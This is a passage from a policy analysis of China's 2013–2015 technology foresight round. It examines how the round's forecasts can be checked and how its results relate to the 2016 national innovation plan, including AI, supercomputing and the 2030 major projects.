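Chips are the weak point. Wu and colleagues put Chinese AI chips more than two generations behind Nvidia's, and estimate that China imports 90% of its high-end chips for training AI. They also criticise Chinese companies for each building their own software for their own chips, which leaves developers with nothing as complete as Nvidia's. They place the chips in the "following" class of the "three runs", up from nothing. Kennedy also sees recent progress in AI chips, but judges that China's chip industry as a whole is advancing mainly at the low end.

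Good models have appeared despite these weaknesses. *The Current State and Challenges of China's Industry and Science and Technology* (2026), a report from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), cites DeepSeek as an example of a company breaking through American technology restrictions, but also lists advanced chips among China's main points of dependence on the United States. A single rating for "AI" would hide this difference between models and chips.

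### Judging a foresight method by its results

There are far too few checkable forecasts to calculate a success rate for the 2013–2015 round, and 陈 presumably chose them because they would interest newspaper readers. A fair test would need the full list of technologies and the year the experts expected each one.

Zhou and colleagues cite Japanese follow-up studies, which found that 62–73% of the topics in Japan's first seven surveys had come true. They note that China has little experience of such checks. The Academy made a start before its 2040 survey by asking experts to review the 2035 list. The experts recommended dropping about 17% of the technologies and revising another 20%. A technology can be dropped because it has already succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how many forecasts were wrong.

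Even a full count would not reveal the problem with AI, because a success rate covers only the topics that the organisers put on the list. A survey could score 100% and still omit the most important technology of the decade. To find such omissions, someone has to start with the technologies that turned out to matter and check whether they were on the list.

Information technology is especially prone to such omissions because it changes quickly. About 45% of all topics changed between Japan's tenth and eleventh surveys, but 60.7% changed in the field that includes information technology. Japan runs its surveys every five years. CASTED left about ten years between the end of one exercise and the end of the next, so its list for this field probably needed replacing well before 2026.

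Broader forecasts are more likely to hold up, but they are less useful. A Chinese Academy of Sciences group predicted in 2009 that information technology would undergo a great transformation between 2020 and 2035, and that the new leading technology would gradually become clear after 2020. Hong (2025), in *Artificial intelligence driven information technology system restructuring and reconstruction*, concludes that the rise of AI bears this out. The timing looks good, though Hong belonged to the group that made the forecast. A ministry reading it in 2009 would not have learned which technology to fund.

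A foresight exercise is supposed to influence spending, so a forecast can come true because the government believed it and paid for the result. This may be part of the reason China has exascale computers. If so, they are better evidence of the state's ability to carry out a project than of the experts' ability to predict one. It is also hard to tell whether overlooking AI set China back. China became one of the two leading countries in the field even though the round gave it little public attention, and no one knows what an earlier push would have achieved.

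## How the round fed the 2016 innovation plan

If the 2013–2015 round affected China's research spending, it probably did so through the 2016 innovation plan. The science ministry commissioned the round and prepared the plan, and many of the same technologies appear in both. But there is little direct evidence that the drafters used the round's results, and much of the overlap has other explanations.

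### From survey to plan

Science minister Wan Gang described the middle of this process in his annual work report to a national conference of science officials in January 2016.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Design of the round begins |
| 2015 | The ministry works on selecting key technologies, drafts the plan and wins approval for its proposed 2030 major projects |
| October 2015 | CASTED's timeline for the round ends |
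| January 2016 | Wan reports that a draft of the plan exists |
| May 2016 | Wang Hongguang of CASTED presents the 280 field-level technologies in Shanghai |
| 22 July 2016 | Officials announce that the State Council has approved the plan |
| 28 July 2016 | The State Council issues the plan |
| 2 August 2016 | 陈's article describes the final 100 technologies |

Given these dates, the list of 100 could only have affected late revisions to the plan. Wan reported that a draft already existed and that the ministry hoped to put it before the State Council by June. According to 沈, in mid-May CASTED still had to choose the 100, along with ten disruptive technologies. The ratings of China's position and the survey results for each field are more likely to have influenced the plan, since CASTED probably had both by October 2015.

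The State Council approved the plan a little later than Wan had hoped. 国新办 (2016), the State Council's press office, announced the decision at a briefing on 22 July. 陈 does not mention the plan, although it had been issued five days earlier. 陈 may not have seen it, since the government's web address for the full text, given in the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains the date 8 August.

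Some funding was already under way before the plan was final. In 科技部 (2016), notice no. 38 of that year, the ministry invited applications to ten research programmes that the State Council had already approved, including one on high-performance computing. According to the notice, proposals came from above and below and were then reviewed by an advisory committee and a conference of ministries. By the end of 2015 the ministry had proposals for 59 such programmes. For these programmes, the plan partly recorded decisions that officials had already made.

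### Official links between the two

The organisers probably meant the round to serve the plan. The clearest statement of its purpose is the title Mu gives it, "Technology Forecast for the 13th National S&T Plan". Mu lists its goals as assessing China's current level, identifying key technologies for the next five to ten years, and advising on the national selection. Mu works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was speaking almost a year after the plan came out, but took the timeline from a CASTED researcher.

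The ministry's own account is less explicit. Wan listed "national key technology selection" among the planning work of 2015, between a review of the previous five-year plan and strategic studies for the new one, and ended the list with the draft. Wan thus included the round's last step in the preparations without claiming that the drafters adopted any of its results.

The plan's drafters had plenty of other material. The ministry studied major issues with the education ministry, the two national academies and the science foundation. It also drew up a list of preparatory research topics, including global trends in innovation, measures of its economic contribution, and ways for science to create jobs. On the day of Wan's report, Vice-Premier Liu Yandong chaired a meeting to collect opinions on the plan.

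The ministry had also timed its survey of the early 2000s to coincide with the drafting of the science plan for 2006–2020 and the 11th Five-Year Plan, according to Tsujino and Yokoo. But Mu argues that before 2012 China had no systematic and direct arrangement for foresight to support policymaking. This implies that something had changed by the 2013–2015 round, though Mu does not describe the new arrangement.

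### Traces in the text

The 2016 innovation plan names as its basis the general five-year plan of March 2016, the national strategy for innovation-driven development, and the science plan for 2006–2020. It does not list the foresight round, but this is only weak evidence that the round had no influence, because the three listed documents are higher-level policies that give the plan its authority. The preparatory studies are not listed either, and their absence does not mean that the ministry ignored them.

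The plan's first chapter has more promising evidence of the round's influence. It describes China as moving "from mainly following to a coexistence of following, running alongside and leading". Wan had used almost the same words in January, under a heading about the "three runs", and 陈 reports "three runs coexist" as the conclusion from the round's 1,426 ratings. Wan's ministry had commissioned the round, so he could easily have taken the idea from its results. CSET's translation of the plan omits "mainly following", so readers need the Chinese text to see how close the match is.

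But neither Wan's report nor the plan includes the percentages. Wan supported the claim with other figures, such as China's expected rise from 21st to 18th in a world ranking of national innovation capacity. The drafters also set a goal of moving from mainly following to mainly running alongside and leading by 2020. Slightly more than half of technologies were rated "following" in the round, so a shift of a few percentage points would have been enough. The ratings were an obvious baseline for that goal, yet none of the plan's 12 main indicators uses them. The indicators include raising research spending from 2.1% to 2.5% of GDP and moving from fourth to second in the world for citations.

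The plan's chapter on management reform calls for a lasting technology foresight mechanism, regular evaluation of China's technological level, and better selection of key technologies. These correspond to the round's three steps, so the drafters evidently knew about the exercise and wanted such work to continue. Another chapter calls for more public participation in foresight, which had been left to experts in the 2013–2015 round.

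The closest match in wording is the definition of disruptive technologies. In 陈's article, these can "change or partly change" the pattern of science, the economy and the environment. The plan has the same Chinese phrase, with society added to the list. Two groups are unlikely to have written this independently. CASTED staff may have helped with the drafting, or the ministry may have used their definition. 陈's article came out after the plan, so CASTED may instead have borrowed the definition from it.

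### Comparing the priorities

Without CASTED's full list, the comparison relies on the priorities 陈 reports. "Absent" in the middle column means only that 陈 does not name the subject.

| Subject | The round's published results | The 2016 innovation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | An exascale machine in ten years | An exascale machine, with China's performance staying at a world-leading level to 2020 |
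| 5G | Part of the mobile internet | Standards, chips and equipment for a commercial launch in 2020 |
| Robots and smart manufacturing | Industrial robots at an advanced international level in five years | A 2030 major project |
| New semiconductor materials and lighting | An industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | At the core of the work on electronic materials |
| Communication by visible light | Going online by the light of street lamps | One of several network technologies |
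| Brain science | How the brain works and how to link it to computers | A 2030 major project |
| Big data | Absent | A 2030 major project |
| Quantum communication and computing | Absent | A 2030 major project |
| AI | Absent by name | An entry of its own, and a candidate for the 2030 projects |
| Smart homes | Part of the mobile internet | Absent |

The overlap is considerable, but several of the matches have an earlier common source. Exascale computing is the best example. *国家高技术研究发展计划（863计划）2015年度项目申报指南*, the 2015 funding guide of the older 863 programme for high technology, already invited two-year projects on the design of an exascale machine, to prepare for supercomputer development in 2016–2020. The guide set an efficiency target of at least 30 billion operations a second per watt, at which an exascale machine would need about 33 megawatts. The ministry therefore did not need the survey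 to identify exascale as the next step. The plan also covers only the years to 2020, while 陈's forecast runs to 2026.

5G belonged to a set of national major projects that the ministry was already running. Robots were a priority of Made in China 2025, and 陈 describes industrial robots as core content of that plan. The drafters of the 2016 innovation plan put Made in China 2025 first among the national strategies they wanted to support. A technology roadmap for Made in China 2025, published in October 2015, included communications equipment, chips, machine tools and robots among its fields. The drafters could have written much of their section on these subjects from the roadmap alone.

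The match on semiconductor materials and lighting is harder to dismiss, because both texts pair the two subjects in the same words. However, Wan's report shows that the ministry already favoured semiconductor lighting and had promoted it with city trials and subsidies.

The top three information technologies in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's survey, which included big data, all have prominent places in the plan. The survey therefore fits the plan more closely than the published results of the 2013–2015 round do. But big data rose to the top only in the survey's second round, months after the ministry had drafted the plan. The planners probably influenced the experts at least as much as the experts influenced them, so a close match alone doesn't show that a survey shaped the plan.

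### AI and the major projects for 2030

The plan's major projects for 2030 are 15 large programmes meant to express the state's strategic aims. Six are science and technology projects:

- aircraft engines and gas turbines
- a deep-sea station
- quantum communication and computers
- brain science and brain-inspired research
- cyberspace security
- deep-space exploration and the servicing of spacecraft in orbit

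The other nine are engineering projects on seeds, clean coal, smart grids, a satellite–ground information network, big data, smart manufacturing and robots, new materials, the environment around Beijing, and health.

陈's article has clear counterparts for about seven of the 15 projects: the deep-sea station, brain science, seeds, clean coal, robots, new materials and health. It has loose counterparts for three more, but nothing of substance on aircraft engines, quantum technology, cyberspace security, deep space or big data. Secrecy probably doesn't explain these gaps, because the State Council published the project list. The reporter may have left these subjects out, or the ministry may have chosen them on other grounds. Either way, the state's leading group on science and education had approved the project proposal by January 2016, months before CASTED settled its final 100.

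AI was not one of the 15 projects. A note at the end of the list names it and deep-earth exploration as areas from which the government might select more. *Pushing the Frontiers* (Zhao 2016), a China Daily article from October, gives the ministry's description of the projects, and AI is still not among the examples. AI is usually said to have been added in 2017, the year the State Council issued a separate development plan for it. By 2020 the ministry was inviting applications to a 2030 major project on AI.

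The 2016 innovation plan lists AI among the fields advancing fastest worldwide and names it, along with the mobile internet and quantum information, as a disruptive technology to develop. AI is also one of ten entries in the plan's information technology programme. The entry aims for human-like intelligence driven by big data and calls for important breakthroughs toward machines with human-like vision, hearing, language and thinking. It sets no numerical target and does not mention safety.

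This is much more than the round's published results contained on AI, so the drafters must have had other sources, unless the unpublished lists contain more. Interest in AI was also growing quickly. In January Wan had mentioned it only once, in a list of information technologies that needed work. Two months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which may have done more for AI's standing in Beijing than any survey. The ministry could have included AI in the original 15 if the round had made a strong case for it, so its later addition suggests that the round had little to do with the decision.

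### Influence or shared opinion

The plan has at least one section on each of the 13 fields in Mu's list, from agriculture to urbanisation, and a passage on international cooperation lists 13 fields that correspond to Mu's one for one. This overlap is not strong evidence that the foresight influenced the plan, because the ministry could have listed fields for cooperation with other countries without a Delphi survey. It is more likely that the ministry divided up science in this way for all its work, and gave CASTED the same headings before any expert had filled in a questionnaire.

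The people involved probably overlapped as well. A leading specialist in supercomputers might advise on the 863 programme, answer CASTED's survey and comment on the draft plan. Exascale computing would then appear in all three, even if nobody in the ministry had read CASTED's report. Such agreement has some value, since one purpose of foresight is to build consensus, but it makes the survey's effect very hard to isolate.

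The round probably contributed some of the plan's language and its general picture of China's position. The case that it determined the plan's information technology priorities is much weaker, because most of the priorities the two share were already government policy.

Better evidence could change that view. The most useful would be the full list of 280 technologies with their survey scores, compared with the programmes that existed in 2013. If technologies with high scores and no previous programme entered the plan more often than similar ones with low scores, that would suggest the survey influenced the plan. Cuts to established programmes after experts rated them poorly would be equally strong evidence. Dated drafts of the plan would show whether such changes came before or after CASTED reported.

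陈 reports that new methods of cleaning flue gas would halve the main pollutants by 2020, and the plan also includes a 50% cut in conventional pollutants from coal. Both figures may come from an older programme, as with exascale computing, but if the number first appeared in CASTED's work, that would be a small piece of evidence that the drafters had used that work.
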